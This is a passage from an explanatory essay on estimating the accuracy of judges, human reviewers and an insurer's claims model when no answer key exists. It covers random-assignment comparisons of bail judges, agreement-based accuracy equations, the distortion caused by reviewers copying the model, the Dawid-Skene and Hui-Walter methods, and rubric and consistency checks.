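A later outcome can replace the panel if it becomes known regardless of what the reviewer decided. For example, a tumour on a scan will usually be discovered eventually, whether or not the radiologist reported it. This doesn't work for bail decisions because of selective labels.

Ben-Michael and colleagues showed that random assignment, which they used in their Dane County trial, still makes a fair comparison possible, and they point out that the same framework can compare different decision-makers. Suppose a court assigns 1,000 cases at random to each of two judges:

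| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then arrested | 100 | 105 |
| Released, not arrested | 600 | 645 |
| Had to pay cash bail | 300 | 250 |

Nobody knows how many of the people who had to pay bail would have avoided arrest if released without it. But because the court assigned cases at random, each judge should have seen about the same number of people who would not be arrested if released. Judge B released 45 more of them, and so must have imposed about 45 fewer unnecessary bail orders. Judge B also released 5 more people who were then arrested. Judge B therefore made about 40 fewer errors overall, although we don't know either judge's total.

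This comparison assumes that a judge affects the outcome only through the decision. If Judge B also gives people a stern talk that keeps them out of trouble, Judge B's decisions will look better than they are. The comparison also assumes that earlier cases don't influence later ones, which is one reason Ben-Michael and colleagues studied only first arrests.

Judge B's advantage could also be luck, since with 1,000 cases each, a gap of 40 errors is well within the range chance could produce. Comparing total errors also counts both kinds of error as equally bad. Anyone who thinks a release followed by an arrest is more than nine times as bad as an unnecessary bail order should prefer Judge A.

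### Estimates without an answer key

Statisticians have also developed ways to estimate how accurate several judges are when nobody knows the right answers. The simplest version follows from the blind-review formula. Take a judge's accuracy, double it and subtract one, and call the result the judge's edge. A coin toss has an edge of 0 and a perfect judge has an edge of 1. If two judges' errors are independent, and each judge is equally accurate on claims that deserve approval and claims that deserve denial, then:

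2 × agreement − 1 = first judge's edge × second judge's edge

With three judges there are three such equations and three unknown edges, so the insurer can solve for all of them. When the expert and the weak reviewer both work blind, the expert agrees with the 90% accurate model on 87.6% of claims, the weak reviewer agrees with it on 74%, and the two reviewers agree with each other on 78.2%. Doubling each figure and subtracting one gives 0.752, 0.48 and 0.564, so:

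model's edge² = 0.752 × 0.48 ÷ 0.564 = 0.64

The model's edge is therefore 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%, which is correct, and the insurer didn't need a panel to find it.

The method fails when reviewers copy. The table shows what happens if each reviewer copies the model on a random half of the claims.

| | True accuracy | Estimate if both reviewers work blind | True accuracy if both copy half | Estimate if both copy half |
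|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 90% | 90% | 90% | 98% |
| Expert | 97% | 97% | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Weak reviewer | 80% | 80% | 85% | 88% |

The model now appears to be the best of the three, although it is less accurate than the expert. The equations treat every match as agreement between two independent opinions, so answers copied from the model count as evidence that the model is accurate. If both reviewers copied all of the model's answers, all three would appear perfect.

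In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a more general method that allows each judge a different error rate for each kind of answer. It usually starts by treating the majority's answers as correct and estimating each judge's error rates from them. It then revises the answers, giving more weight to the judges who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the answers stop changing. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two tests can be enough if researchers apply both to two populations in which different shares of people have the disease. The results then give six independent figures for six unknowns: the share of people who are ill in each population, and two error rates for each test.

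With six figures and six unknowns, no data are left to check the assumptions. Hui and Walter's method requires each test to be equally accurate in both populations, and both methods in their standard form require errors to be independent. An insurer that compared two hospitals would get wrong estimates if its model were less accurate for one hospital's patients.

Using only blind first judgements removes the copying, but reviewers and the model can still make the same errors, as they did in the privacy test. An estimate that assumed their errors were independent would have overstated the accuracy of both. These methods are most useful for deciding which reviewers or cases a panel should look at, and using them to replace the panel is riskier.

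### When the experts disagree too

Experts disagree, so a panel's judgment could be seen as just another opinion. When the model is very good, even a few mistakes by the panel can ruin the measurement.

Suppose the model is right on 990 of 1,000 claims, and a single expert who is wrong 3% of the time decides which answers count as correct. The expert will mark about 30 of the model's right answers as wrong and correctly identify nearly all of its 10 real errors. The insurer will believe that the model made about 39 errors, but about three-quarters of these are the expert's mistakes. A reviewer who corrects 70% of the real errors and changes only 2% of the right recommendations will seem to have corrected 19% of the model's errors.

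If three such experts judge every claim separately and the majority decides, the panel will mark only about 3 of the model's right answers as wrong, as long as the experts' mistakes are independent. The same reviewer's r will appear to be 56%, which is closer but still too low, and the judging will cost three times as much. This is another reason to use planted files. A panel can spend an afternoon on each file and discard any it can't settle, and the insurer can use the rest for years.

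An insurer that excludes claims its experts can't settle should report how many it excluded, because human judgement may matter most in those claims. It could instead keep these claims and give partial credit. If four of five experts would approve a stay, a reviewer who approves it gets 0.8 of a mark and one who refuses it gets 0.2. This scoring reflects the experts' disagreement, but it still penalises a reviewer who sees something that most of the panel missed.

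People can often agree more easily on what a good decision has to take into account than on the decision itself. Dietz describes a way of grading AI systems' written answers that starts with a list of what matters. Experts list the separate points and label each one as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid. A language model then checks which points each answer contains. The experts write the list before the model suggests anything, and the model can help with the wording but can't add points.

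An insurer could adapt this to its reviewers' written reasons. For the patient with the broken hip, a reviewer must say whether the patient can climb stairs, should say who is at home to help, and should not rely on the average stay of other patients. Two reviewers could reach opposite decisions and both get full marks. But a reviewer could learn to mention the stairs without thinking about them, so the insurer would still need to check decisions on claims that have a clear answer.

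The insurer can also measure a reviewer's consistency without knowing the right answer. It can give the reviewer the same file twice, several months apart and with the names changed, and hide the model's recommendation both times. Suppose the reviewer approves the stay in March and refuses it in September. If only one decision was acceptable, the reviewer was wrong once. If either was acceptable, the patient's care depended on when the file was reviewed. Consistent answers don't show that a reviewer is right, though, because the reviewer may have made the same mistake both times.
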